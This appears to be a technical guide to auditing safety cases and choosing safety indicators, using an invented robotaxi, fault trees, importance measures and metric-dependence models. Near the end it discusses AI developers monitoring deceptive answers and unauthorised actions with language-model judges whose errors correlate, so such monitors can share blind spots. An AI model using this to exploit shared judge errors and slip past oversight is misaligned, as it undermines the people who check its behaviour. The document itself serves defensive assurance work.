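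A column can also be empty. The company might record how smoothly its cars corner, although none of the ten elements depends on that. The auditor should ask the person who requested the metric why they wanted it, because an engineer may have been worried about something missing from the safety argument, such as worn steering parts. In that case the matrix needs a new row. Empty columns are likely in any large installation. A seminar announcement in CERN's *RAWG Meeting* notes that complex systems log large volumes of data and that it can be hard to tell how particular data relate to safety.

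Rees and colleagues derived 19 indicators, 12 lagging and 7 leading, mainly from important claims and from nodes marking unresolved risks or unfinished parts of the argument. CERN's experts considered them reasonable and said that existing data analysis covered most of them. This is good evidence that a safety case can yield sensible indicators, but weaker evidence about coverage, because the team started from claims that looked measurable and did not publish a list of the elements left without an indicator. Even if each indicator covered five different elements, the set would cover only 95 of the 322 candidates.

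### Searching a safety case with queries

Engineers can find the empty rows by eye when there are ten elements, but this is impractical with hundreds. AdvoCATE, a safety case tool developed at NASA's Ames Research Center, lets them attach labels to any node and search for combinations of labels and node types. Denney, Pai and Dwight Naylor introduced its query language in 2014.

One query on the Swift's safety case selects every claim labeled "regulation" and everything beneath it. AdvoCATE returns two branches and hides the rest, so an engineer can see at once that neither branch has its evidence yet. A narrower query for the regulation on approach speeds during landing returns only one of the two.

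For a coverage audit, somebody would need to label each element with how it could be observed and which metric, if any, serves it. A query for observable elements without a metric would then return A8, A9 and A10. AdvoCATE can also test a rule across a whole argument and list the nodes that break it. Denney and Pai test whether every claim in the Swift fragment eventually leads to evidence, and the tool lists the claims that don't. A company could write a rule that every observable element must have a metric, and have AdvoCATE check it whenever somebody saves a change.

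The query language can also calculate ratios, but their names can be misleading. One of Denney and Pai's examples, "developedClaimRatio", divides the number of undeveloped claims by the total number of claims. A higher value therefore means that more work remains, although the name suggests the opposite.

Other tools can search several documents at once, which helps when the assumptions are in a hazard analysis and the claims are in a diagram. *Querying Automotive System Models and Safety Artifacts* (2020) demonstrates queries across linked design models, hazard analyses and safety cases for a vehicle's lane management system.

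A query can return only what somebody has entered. If nobody has written down that remote staff must answer within 20 seconds, no query will show that this assumption lacks a metric. If an engineer has assigned an unsuitable metric to the independence of the sensors, the query won't flag it. Queries save the auditor a lot of searching, but people still have to extract the elements and judge the cells.

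In their 2024 paper, Denney and Pai describe a later prototype of AdvoCATE that links indicators directly to claims and assumptions in the safety case, and to hazardous events and the barriers against them. It displays the indicators in a table, in green when the threshold condition holds and in red when it does not. Each row is an indicator, so an assumption without one does not appear in the table. Every row for the robotaxi could be green while A8, A9 and A10 went unmonitored.

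### Denney and Pai's consistency condition

The same paper outlines a mathematical condition for keeping a safety argument and its indicators consistent. Denney and Pai use "safety measurement basis" to mean the indicators, the metrics and measurements behind them, and their links to the safety case. They then define two maps.

- F takes an argument and extracts the indicators associated with it, which gives a measurement basis.
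- G takes a measurement basis and builds a skeleton argument around it. The skeleton works backwards from each harmful outcome. It argues that the outcome is acceptably unlikely because its causes have the stated probabilities and the barriers against them work. The indicators monitor those probabilities and barriers.

Let I be the identity map, which leaves its input unchanged, and let F;G mean applying F and then G. The argument and the indicators are consistent if

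F;G ≤ I and G;F = I.

The inequality starts from an argument *a*. Extracting its indicators and building a skeleton from them gives G(F(*a*)). The original argument must contain all the reasoning in that skeleton, and may contain more, so it has to include the reasons the company has these indicators. The equation, F(G(*s*)) = *s*, starts from a measurement basis *s*. Building a skeleton from *s* and extracting its indicators must return exactly *s*. Denney and Pai intend the equation to ensure that the measurement basis represents "all quantifiable components of the argument".

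The answering time of remote staff is a useful test because it is quantifiable but has no indicator. If the company has written A9 into its argument and F extracts only indicators that somebody has already linked, F returns the indicators for A1 to A7 from the robotaxi's argument. G then builds a skeleton with claims for those seven elements. The original argument contains all seven, so the inequality holds. Extracting the indicators from the skeleton returns the same set, so the equation also holds. Both parts of the condition are therefore satisfied without revealing that the answering time is unmonitored.

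F could instead produce an indicator for every quantifiable claim in the argument, whether or not the company already has one. F(*a*) would then include an indicator for the 20-second limit that is missing from the company's actual set *s*. Comparing F(*a*) with *s* would reveal the gap, but someone has to do this separately, because the equation G;F = I starts from the company's indicators and never involves the original argument.

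The condition therefore catches a missing indicator only if F returns every quantifiable claim and the auditor also checks that F(*a*) = *s*. Denney and Pai describe F as extracting the "associated indicators", which suggests the narrower version, but their stated aim requires the broader one. They outline the condition only briefly, so they may still settle the point.

Building the broader F would take much of the same work as building the matrix, because somebody has to decide which claims are quantifiable. "Remote staff answer within 20 seconds" contains a number that can serve as a threshold, but F would exclude "Pedestrians behave as modelled" until an engineer specified how far a pedestrian may stray from the predicted path. It would also omit the assumption about fault reporting if nobody had added it to the argument.

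## Ranking assumptions when there are hundreds

The robotaxi's matrix has only three rows without a metric, so the company could work on all of them at once. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider yields 322 candidate rows, and no operator would build an indicator for every one. A priority audit ranks the rows by how much depends on them. If engineers already have a model that calculates risk, they can get much of the ranking from it. Otherwise they have to use judgement that others can check.

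### Working from a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that traces a harmful event back to the component failures that could cause it. In *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, Jaradat and Punnekkat give an eight-step method that uses a fault tree to choose which failure rates an operator should monitor.

1. Calculate the probability of the harmful event from the assumed failure rates. To do this, engineers find the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the event. They multiply the probabilities within each set and add up the results.
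2. Rank the components by risk achievement worth (RAW). This is the probability of the harmful event if the component has certainly failed, divided by the event's present probability.
3. Let engineers who know the system adjust the ranking. They might drop a highly ranked component because its failure rate is very stable.
4. For each chosen component, calculate how far its failure rate could rise before the harmful event became more likely than the requirement allows.
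5. Write this limit into a safety contract, a short record of a guarantee and the assumptions behind it.
6. Attach the contract to the fault tree and to the claim in the safety argument that relies on the failure rate.
7. Count failures in service and compare the observed rate with the limit.
8. If the rate exceeds the limit, follow the contract's references to the parts of the tree and the argument that need another look.

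Jaradat and Punnekkat apply the method to a battery-powered vehicle that carries materials around a factory where people also work. The harmful event is that the moving vehicle stops detecting obstacles. Any one of three failures in the control system or its power supply would cause this, as would the loss of signals from both of the vehicle's lidars. Each lidar has four possible faults, which makes 16 pairs. With the three single failures, there are 19 minimal cut sets. The calculated probability of the harmful event is 7.36 in 100 million, below the limit of 10 in 100 million.

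| Failure | Probability per 100 million | RAW | Rate could rise to | Priority in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control system fails | 0.35 | 13.6 million | 8.5 times | 1 |
| Wiring fault between battery and control system | 4.38 | 13.6 million | 1.6 times | – |
| Control system stuck on an empty or faulty battery | 2.63 | 13.6 million | 2 times | 3 |
| One lidar fails | 175 | 26 | 8,100 times | 2 |
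| Wiring fault at one lidar | 4.38 | 26 | 325,000 times | – |

The first three failures have the same RAW because each makes the harmful event certain. A lidar failure has a much lower RAW because the other lidar would also have to stop working.

Jaradat and Punnekkat assume that the control system has top priority so that the later steps have a clear subject. An auditor should question that choice. The wiring fault between the battery and the control system has the same RAW as the control system, accounts for about 60% of the calculated probability and has the smallest margin, but they give it no priority.

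The control system's contract guarantees that the system's failure rate stays below 8.5 times the assumed value. It lists four assumptions: the assumed rate is constant, the control system is independent of other components, the factory has installed it as the manufacturer recommends, and it works in an environment similar to the one where the rate was estimated. These assumptions also need rows in the traceability matrix, because a hotter or dustier factory could make the last one false long before anyone had counted enough failures to notice. Jaradat (2018), in *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases*, also uses such contracts to trace which parts of a safety case a design change affects.

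The first of two faults in the published thresholds is a mix-up of units. Jaradat and Punnekkat label the probabilities as hourly and compare them with an hourly limit, but the figures cover a year because they multiplied each hourly failure rate by a test interval of 8,760 hours. This does not change the order of the components, but it makes the thresholds far too strict. The control system's threshold allows one failure in about 33 million years of continuous running, so a single failure in any real fleet would break the contract. With consistent units, it would allow about one in 1,100 years, which a fleet of 1,000 vehicles could check.

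The second fault is that each threshold assumes all the other components still fail at their original rates, which makes the thresholds too lax. If both lidars deteriorated to just below their limits, neither contract would be broken, but the probability of losing detection would be about 2 in 10,000, or 2,000 times its limit. The operator should also put all the observed rates into the fault tree together and recalculate the total.

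### Three measures of importance

RAW is one of several importance measures that engineers calculate from fault trees. A smaller tree shows how they differ. In this tree, harm occurs if C fails, or if A and B both fail. The three fail independently, with probabilities of 0.01 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.0001 for C, so the probability of harm is about 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0003.

Birnbaum importance is the probability of harm if the component has failed, minus the probability of harm if it works. Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the current risk that comes from minimal cut sets containing the component.

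| Component | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 67% | 67 |
| B | 0.01 | 67% | 34 |
| C | 1.0 | 33% | 3,300 |

Fussell-Vesely importance helps a designer who wants to reduce current risk. Halving A's failure probability would remove a third of the risk, while halving C's would remove a sixth. A and B share one cut set, so the same two thirds of the risk counts toward the importance of both.

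Birnbaum importance measures how much an error in an estimate affects the risk. If A's true failure probability were 0.02 instead of 0.01, the risk would rise by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. If C's were 0.0002 instead of 0.0001, the risk would rise by 0.0001. C has the higher Birnbaum importance, but doubling A's probability raises the risk more because A's probability is larger to begin with.

RAW is most useful for deciding which components an operator must keep working. It ranks C first by a factor of 50, because nothing else prevents harm once C has failed. But an operator who monitored only the component with the highest RAW would ignore A and B, which account for two thirds of the current risk.

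RAW is also the closest of the three to criticality, but the two differ because an assumption about a component can be false while the component still works. If A failed 5 times in 100 instead of once, the risk would be 3.7 times the original figure, far below its RAW of 67. Other assumptions, such as the independence of A and B, have no box in the tree. If B always failed whenever A did, the risk would be 34 times as high. The auditor therefore has to recalculate the tree to find an assumption's criticality instead of taking it from the RAW column.

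### The value of watching

An element can be highly critical and still be a poor candidate for a new indicator, because it is very unlikely to become false or because people would notice at once if it did. A simple formula takes both into account:

value of watching = yearly chance of becoming false × added harm per year while false × years of delay in discovery avoided

The result is the harm avoided per year, in the company's chosen unit, such as expected serious injuries across the fleet. Suppose one assumption has a 0.01 chance of becoming false each year and would then add 50 units of harm per year. Another has a 0.1 chance and would add 2 units. An indicator that reveals the problem a year sooner avoids 0.01 × 50 × 1 = 0.5 units for the first assumption and 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2 units for the second. The first assumption ranks higher because its failure would do much more harm, although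 it is ten times less likely to become false.

That order depends on how long staff would take to notice each problem without an indicator. If they would notice the severe problem within three months anyway, an indicator could reveal it at most a quarter of a year sooner and would be worth no more than 0.125 units. The milder assumption would then rank first.

A blind metric has no value under this formula because it avoids no delay. If an indicator catches only half of the ways an assumption can become false, the auditor should halve its value. The formula also assumes that somebody fixes the problem once the indicator reveals it. Some assumptions may be false from the start, like the one about jaywalkers in Uber's design. For these, the auditor can replace the yearly chance with the probability that the assumption is already false, which gives a one-off benefit.

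Cost can change the order again. If the indicator for the severe assumption needs new sensors costing $100,000 a year and the one for the mild assumption needs a $2,000 database query, the query prevents 20 times as much harm per dollar.

### Judging vulnerability instead of likelihood

Fault trees and the value of watching both need probabilities. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) argues that the available estimates are often too poor to use. Separate groups assessing the same system have calculated widely different frequencies. Many analyses leave out operator error, bad management decisions and software, whose unsafe behaviour is hard or impossible to express as a probability. Boeing assumed that the lithium-ion batteries on its 787 would fail in a certain way once in 10 million flight hours, but they did so twice in the first 52,000,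 nearly 400 times the assumed rate. An error that large would far outweigh the difference between 0.5 and 0.2 in the example above.

Leveson adds that likelihood estimates give people a reason to stop thinking about a hazard. After accidents, investigators commonly find that somebody had identified the hazard and dismissed it as too unlikely. People also tend to judge an event improbable when they can't easily imagine how it would happen.

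Leveson's alternative is to judge vulnerability, meaning whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. Engineers rate failure only as possible or impossible, and every assumption rated possible is a candidate for monitoring. They can treat extremely implausible events, such as a meteorite hitting an aircraft, as impossible. A rating may change later, so the operator has to keep reassessing it.

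Leveson accepts that plausibility may serve as a proxy for likelihood, but argues that choosing between two categories leaves less room for error than giving a figure such as 3.5 in 10 million or a vague label such as "remote". This is convincing as a reason to keep an assumption on the list, because an engineer who can't tell whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 can still see that it isn't zero.

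But two categories do not rank the assumptions within them. If 240 of the 300 assumptions in a safety case could plausibly fail, the operator still has to decide which gets the first indicator. Leveson points out that occasional checks are cheap. Spending one hour on each of the 240 assumptions every three months would take 960 hours a year, roughly half of one engineer's working time. A large company could afford that but not 240 automatic measurements, so it needs another basis for choosing among the plausible failures.

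Auditors can rank assumptions by the consequences of their failure, which are often easier to estimate than its likelihood. Leveson's approach comes partly from assumption-based planning, which the US research organisation RAND developed mainly for the US Army's medium- and long-term planning. Planners using it look for assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force major changes to the plan, and vulnerable if plausible events could make it fail within the plan's lifetime.

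In a safety argument, an assumption is load-bearing if its failure would leave an important claim unsupported, and vulnerable if something could make it false. The assumption that a faster car needs more distance to stop is load-bearing but not vulnerable. The assumption that the robotaxi runs approved software is vulnerable because a faulty update could make it false, but it may bear little load if most versions behave alike. The assumption that pedestrians behave as modelled is both load-bearing and vulnerable, so it should rank near the top.

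Assumption-based planning also uses signposts, which are foreseeable changes that call for a review. A robotaxi company could treat its launch in a new city as a signpost for the assumption about pedestrians. That assumption may have been only slightly vulnerable in the first city but could be much more vulnerable in a city where people routinely cross between moving cars.

### Combining expert scores

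With hundreds of items, the auditor may want to sort them into more than two categories. In *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA*, El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues (2025) rank unsafe control actions, which are commands or decisions that could lead to a loss in a particular situation. They used STPA, a hazard analysis method that Leveson's group developed, to find 318 such actions in planned UK flights by electric aircraft that take off vertically.

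The first part of each action's score is its severity multiplied by the influence of whoever takes it. Severity runs from 1 to 20, and influence from 1 for the aircraft's commander to 6 for the regulator, since a bad decision by the regulator can affect every operator and airfield. The second part is an expert rating. Experts score each action from 1 to 3 on operational disruption, criticality, detectability and effect on others, and mark whether it is likely to occur. A computer then changes the scores at random by up to 10%, ranks the actions again and repeats this 1,000 times. Each action's average rank and the spread of its ranks determine its expert rating. A five-by-five matrix combines the two parts and puts 110 of the 318 actions in the high-priority group.

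El Badaoui and colleagues report that the project's participants, who included the UK Civil Aviation Authority, found the results useful for discussion and early decisions. This supports using the method to organise a meeting. The evidence that it finds the most dangerous actions is much weaker, because nobody has compared the ranking with later incidents or an independent calculation of risk.

The random changes are also too small to represent real disagreement. A score of 2 can rise only to 2.2, and a score of 3 can fall only to 2.7, so the simulation never reproduces two experts choosing neighbouring scores. El Badaoui and colleagues found that two of their experts ranked a pair of actions in opposite order. A better test would be to rank the items using each expert's scores separately and see which stay near the top.

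The first part of the score, severity multiplied by influence, can also give a misleading ranking. If a commander requests landing too late while descending towards a busy airfield in poor visibility, people could die. This gets the maximum severity of 20, but the commander's influence is 1, so the product is 20. If the regulator issues a certificate too late, the flight is delayed and the company loses business. This gets a severity of 12 and an influence of 6, so the product is 72. The expert ratings partly correct this by favouring the landing request. El Badaoui and colleagues acknowledge that using one influence value for everything a person or organisation does may be inaccurate.

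An auditor who adapts the method to assumptions should leave commercial losses out of the severity scale and replace the hierarchy with a count of the claims that depend on each assumption. A group of 110 items is still too large for a first round of new indicators, so the auditor would need to sort it again.

### Confidence as a guide to importance

Several researchers calculate how confident a reader should be in a safety argument. An assessor assigns each piece of evidence a number for how strongly they believe it, and a rule uses these numbers to calculate confidence in the top claim. The assessor can then lower one number at a time to see which piece of evidence the top claim depends on most.

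*Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) works through one step of such a calculation. The claim is that the temperature will fall below freezing overnight. The assessor has a belief of 0.9 in a weather model's results and 0.7 in historical records. They judge that their belief in the claim would fall by 80% if only the model were wrong and by 30% if only the records were. They also take off 20% for anything the evidence doesn't cover, which leaves a belief of 0.67 in the claim. This drops to 0.52 if belief in the records falls to zero, and to 0.15 if belief in the model does instead.

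The model therefore matters much more than the records. This result mostly reflects the judgement the assessor made in choosing 80% and 30%. In a larger argument, the calculation can reveal something new, because the effects of many such choices are hard to work out without it.

The rule for combining confidence values also affects the ranking. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) used simple rules. One multiplies the confidence in all the supporting claims, and a more cautious one adds up the doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence. With 100 items of evidence at 0.99 each, multiplying gives a confidence of 0.37, and adding the doubts gives a confidence of zero. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use, because the results are very low and hardly depend on the shape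 of the argument.

Simply adding up doubts has a serious drawback for ranking. A doubt of 0.01 counts the same wherever it occurs, so the auditor learns nothing about which evidence matters most to the argument. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a presentation on software for building safety arguments, recommends adding up doubts only for tracking weak and strong parts, comparing arguments and assessing remaining risks. It rules out using the sum for overall decisions.

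The newer method uses different formulas depending on why a claim has several supporting claims. For instance, testing and code analysis may each rule out problems that the other misses, so together they can justify more confidence than either alone. This is closer to how people reason about evidence, but the assessor still supplies the probabilities.

In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve earlier proposals and, for nine of them, found examples that gave implausible results. They concluded that such techniques need further validation before anyone uses them to decide whether to put a critical system into service. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their new method avoids these counterexamples. That removes one objection but does not show that assessors using the method make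 better decisions.

Practitioners also doubt numerical methods. Of the 19 Diemert interviewed, 13 had a negative opinion of them and only two had used one on a real system. Many came from Diemert's professional network, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Effort is another obstacle, because some methods require two to four inputs per node, or 1,000 to 2,000 for an argument with 500 nodes.

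A priority audit has to establish how much each assumption matters, which even a perfect measure of confidence would not show. The robotaxi company might be very unsure whether depot operators report every fault, yet that assumption might have little effect on risk. Low confidence is a good reason to look for better evidence, but it justifies a new indicator only if the element also matters.

### Sorting several hundred rows

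An auditor with 300 rows can combine the more dependable parts of these methods. The auditor should start with quick questions so that only some rows need detailed estimates.

1. Ask whether each element could plausibly become false during the system's life, or might be false already. Two people answer separately, and one "yes" is enough to keep the row. Suppose this removes 60 rows, each with a written reason.
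2. For the remaining 240, ask what would still prevent serious harm if the element were false. Rows with no other safeguard go into the first group, those with one into the second and the rest into the third. If a single fault could also remove the other safeguards, move the row up. Suppose the groups contain 25, 70 and 145 rows.
3. For the 95 rows in the first two groups, find the added harm. Recalculate the risk model if it includes the element, and otherwise estimate to the nearest factor of ten.
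4. Estimate the yearly chance of becoming false and the delay that an indicator would avoid, then multiply to get the value of watching.
5. Raise and lower each uncertain estimate by a factor of ten. Rows that stay near the top get indicators first. Those that move a long way need better data or a second opinion.
6. Show the order to people from design, operations and maintenance, and record the reason for every row they move. The rows that don't get an indicator go on a schedule of periodic checks.

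This would take each assessor about 57 hours, or seven working days, before the final review, assuming one minute per row for the first step, five for the second and 20 for the three estimation steps.

The second step sorts most of the assumptions and needs no probabilities. Engineers can still get it wrong by counting a safeguard that is documented but rarely works, so they should name each safeguard and the evidence for it. The factor of ten in the fifth step is a compromise that covers many ordinary errors of judgement, but it would not have covered the error in Boeing's estimate for its batteries. Rows in the first group should therefore keep at least a frequent manual check, however unlikely their failure seems.

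### Weights for the robotaxi

The robotaxi company's argument has only ten elements, so its engineers estimate the criticality of each one directly and scale the estimates to add up to 100. These weights, like the rest of the example, are invented.

| Element | Weight |
|---|---|
| A1. The detector misses pedestrians no more often than in testing | 20 |
| A2. Driving conditions stay within the tested range | 10 |
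| A3. The vehicle matches the test platform | 2 |
| A4. The car runs approved software | 2 |
| A5. Technicians calibrate the camera on schedule | 3 |
| A6. Camera drift stays within limits | 3 |
| A7. Camera and lidar fail independently | 10 |
| A8. Pedestrians behave as modelled | 30 |
| A9. Remote staff answer within 20 seconds | 15 |
| A10. Depot operators report faults | 5 |

The lidar can usually make up for a badly calibrated camera but not for a wrong model of pedestrians, so A5 and A6 have low weights and A8 has the highest. If the engineers had overestimated A8 by a factor of two, its weight would fall to 15 on the same scale, tied with A9 and behind only A1.

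The weights measure only criticality, so the company must also consider how likely each element is to become false and how soon anyone would notice. Suppose A8 has a 5% chance of becoming false each year and A5 has a 50% chance. If the weights stand for units of added harm per year, both elements have an expected harm of 1.5 units for each year that the problem goes unnoticed. Nobody monitors A8, so a new indicator might reveal the problem a year sooner, which would prevent 1.5 units of expected harm. The maintenance records already cover A5, so a second indicator might reveal the problem only two weeks sooner, which would prevent about 0.06 units.

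## When one metric stands behind many assumptions

The seven robotaxi elements with a metric have a combined weight of 50. Three of them, with a combined weight of 40, rely only on M1, the rate at which camera and lidar disagree about pedestrians. These are the detector's performance (A1), the driving conditions (A2) and the independence of the two sensors (A7). If M1 stops detecting problems, the matrix will still show seven filled rows, but only four elements, with a combined weight of 10, will be monitored.

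### One shared metric or eight separate ones

Suppose a company has eight assumptions to monitor, and any metric has a 5% chance of being unable to detect when an assumption fails. The company could use one metric for all eight or an independent metric for each.

| | One shared metric | Eight independent metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of unwatched assumptions | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance that at least one is unwatched | 5% | 34% |
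| Chance that all eight are unwatched | 5% | About 4 in 100 billion |

Sharing one metric across many assumptions makes gaps rarer but much larger. If each false assumption caused separate harm, the expected harm would be the same in both columns, and the company might reasonably choose the cheaper option.

But safety arguments often rely on one safeguard to make up for another's failure. If harm occurs only when two particular assumptions are both false and nobody has noticed, a shared metric leaves both unwatched 5% of the time, while two independent metrics would do so 0.25% of the time.

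### Tracing each column to its source

Columns with different names in the matrix can still depend on the same data source, software or people. Counts of missed pedestrians and near misses may both come from one lidar or one log. Even if the sensors are separate, a single program may match the time stamps, remove duplicates and upload the results, so an error in it would affect both counts. If the same mechanics write the change reports and the maintenance records, a busy month could leave gaps in both. An AI developer may track separate rates for deceptive answers and unauthorised actions even though one language model judges the transcripts for both.

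To find these connections, the auditor starts with a number on the dashboard and works backwards to the physical event, asking at each step which program, person or instrument supplied the input. It is best to follow an actual value, such as last Tuesday's disagreement rate, because a diagram of the data system may be out of date. For the robotaxi, the result might look like this:

| Metric | Source of the record | Route to the company | Weight |
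|---|---|---|---|
| M1. Sensor disagreements | Camera, lidar and matching software | Car's mobile link | 40 |
| M2. Vehicle change reports | Workshop mechanics | Workshop database | 2 |
| M3. Software version check | Car's computer | Car's mobile link | 2 |
| M4. Maintenance records | Workshop mechanics | Workshop database | 6 |

Metrics M1 and M3 use the same mobile link and have a combined weight of 42. M2 and M4 depend on the same mechanics and database and have a combined weight of 8. A broken link is easier to notice than a gap in the mechanics' records, as long as somebody checks for missing data.

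Sharing also affects the evidence developers gather before deployment. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) describes a situation in which engineers discovered, after issuing a safety case, that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. Every test that used it was in doubt. Those tests supported different branches of the argument, and the usual tree diagram has no way to link them.

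Their remedy is to annotate each item of evidence with the people who produced and approved it, the equipment they used, and the dates of submission and approval. A program then searches for suspicious patterns and recalculates confidence in the top claim, treating all the affected evidence as doubtful at once. They tried this on an invented but realistic safety case for a train control system, with 58 claims, 42 items of evidence and five reasoning steps. The program flagged a 29-page report that one engineer had approved less than three hours after its submission. The same engineer had approved almost all the verification reports, and treating all those approvals as doubtful cut confidence in the top claim by 67.68%.

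The warning is debatable, since three hours allows about six minutes a page. It is more useful to learn how much of the argument depended on one reviewer, because the company could then ask a second person to check a few of the reports before anything went wrong. Hobbs and colleagues found it tedious to enter the annotations by hand and expect companies to take them from their document control systems. They also point out that a reviewer could defeat the check by leaving a report unread for two days and then approving it.

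An auditor can annotate each metric in the same way, listing the sensor, log, software, staff and any AI judge it depends on. The list could go on indefinitely, to the supplier of the sensor and then the supplier of the sensor's components, so it is sensible to stop where a fault would no longer affect more than one metric.

### The effective number of metrics

A single figure can show how heavily the monitoring depends on a few metrics. The auditor divides the weight behind each metric by the total watched weight, squares these shares, adds them up and takes the inverse:

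effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

The robotaxi's four metrics have shares of 0.80, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.12. The squares of these shares add up to about 0.66, so the effective number of metrics is 1/0.66, or about 1.5. It would be 4 if the metrics carried equal weight. Treating each of the two groups as one metric lowers the effective number to about 1.4. If two metrics served the same element, the auditor would first have to divide that element's weight between them.

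The effective number can rise when the monitoring gets worse. Without M1, the other three metrics would have shares of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the effective number would be about 2.3, even though the watched weight would have fallen to 10. The auditor should therefore always report the effective number and the watched weight together.

### Why M1 cannot reveal a failure of A7

M1 does not register a pedestrian whom both sensors miss. The table shows the outcomes for 10,000 pedestrians if each sensor missed 1 in 100 independently, as the company assumes, and in two situations where the misses are not independent.

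| Situation | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors fail independently | 100 | 100 | 1 | 198 |
| Half of each sensor's misses are shared | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Fog impairs both sensors | 500 | 500 | 450 | 100 |

In the second situation, the car overlooks 50 times as many pedestrians as the company calculated, while M1 falls by half. An engineer watching the dashboard would probably conclude that the sensors had improved. The company could treat an unexplained fall as a warning too, but a better camera would produce the same fall.

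The auditor should therefore remove M1 from the row for A7. That leaves six watched elements with a combined weight of 40, even when M1 is working properly. In fog, the camera misses five times as many pedestrians as in testing (A1), and the car may have left the tested range of conditions (A2), but M1 reads half its normal value. A failure of A7 can thus also stop M1 from detecting failures of A1 and A2.

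In *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)*, Koopman suggests using three kinds of sensor to detect misses. The car acts on the majority verdict, and the operator counts how often one sensor is outvoted. It also matters whether a sensor is outvoted more often for certain kinds of object. If three independent sensors each missed 1 pedestrian in 100, about 294 pedestrians in 10,000 would be missed by exactly one sensor, so the operator would quickly have plenty of data on each sensor.

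This count is misleading when two of the three sensors miss the same pedestrian. The third sensor detects the pedestrian but is outvoted, so its correct detection looks like a false one in the data. If all three miss the pedestrian, nothing is counted.

The third sensor is still valuable for A7 if the company examines the detections that only this sensor makes instead of dismissing them as false alarms. Suppose a radar detects 80% of the pedestrians that both camera and lidar miss. If half of each sensor's misses are shared, the radar would catch 40 of the 50 joint misses in 10,000. Someone would have to separate these from the radar's false alarms, which may number in the hundreds.

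### How much a second metric helps

A company that depends too heavily on one metric can add another for the same assumption. The benefit depends on how often the two would go blind for the same reason. Reliability engineers estimate this with the beta-factor model, which splits a component's failure probability Q into two parts. The part (1 − β)Q comes from causes that affect only that component, and the part βQ comes from shared causes that disable the whole group. For two metrics,

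chance that both are blind ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

With Q = 5% and β = 0.1, this is 0.005 + 0.045² ≈ 0.007, or 0.7%. For two independent metrics, it would be 0.25%. Adding a second metric is still worthwhile because it reduces the chance from 5% to 0.7%. But a third would reduce it only to about 0.5%, because extra metrics of the same kind don't remove the shared causes.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a more detailed model than the beta-factor model for its own power plant analyses. According to NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the beta-factor model ignores shared causes that disable some components in a group but not all of them, which makes no difference when the group has only two. The handbook describes the simpler model as useful when data on shared failures are limited, which is likely to be the case for field metrics.

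Choosing β is the hard part. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), researchers at the Norwegian institute SINTEF reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations, looking for similar components that had failed from the same root cause within a limited time. They recommend β values from 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's 2013 data handbook. For gas detectors, the value rose from 7% to 15%.

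Hauge and colleagues conclude that earlier calculations may have overestimated the independence of redundant equipment. With β at 15%, the chance that both metrics are blind would be about 0.9%. Their numbers varied widely between installations, and detectors on an oil platform are only a rough guide to metrics in a database. β could be lower for two metrics from unrelated sources, but it could be close to 1 for two calculated from the same lidar log, in which case the second metric would add almost nothing.

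Dependence can also weaken the argument that the metrics are meant to monitor. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, analyse a claim that a software-based safety system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The argument has two legs, a series of tests without failures and a formal verification that the system meets its specification. In one example, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12. Multiplying the two doubts gives 0.014, but the combined doubt is 0.045, about three times as high. One reason is that a mistake in the specification could also affect the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether the system passed each test.

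Littlewood and Wright also found examples in which favorable evidence lowered confidence. In one, confidence in the claim fell from 0.996 to 0.668 after 17,921 tests without a failure, because so many passes made it more likely that the oracle was missing failures. In another, testing alone gave a confidence of 0.9996, and adding a successful verification reduced it to 0.967. They chose the inputs to explore what their model could do, and some look unrealistic, so the examples don't show how often this happens in practice.

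The reasoning about the oracle also applies to a metric that never raises an alarm. Suppose a metric has a 5% chance of being blind, and a working one would have only a 10% chance of recording no violations in a year. After a year with none recorded, the chance that the metric is blind rises to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 34%. The auditor should test the metric before counting that year in its favour.

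### AI models as judges

Developers often use one language model to judge another's output, and may add a second judge from a different company as a safeguard. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how often models make the same mistakes. In one of their datasets, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers. The study also found that judges tended to overrate models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

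Adding more judges brings little improvement. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

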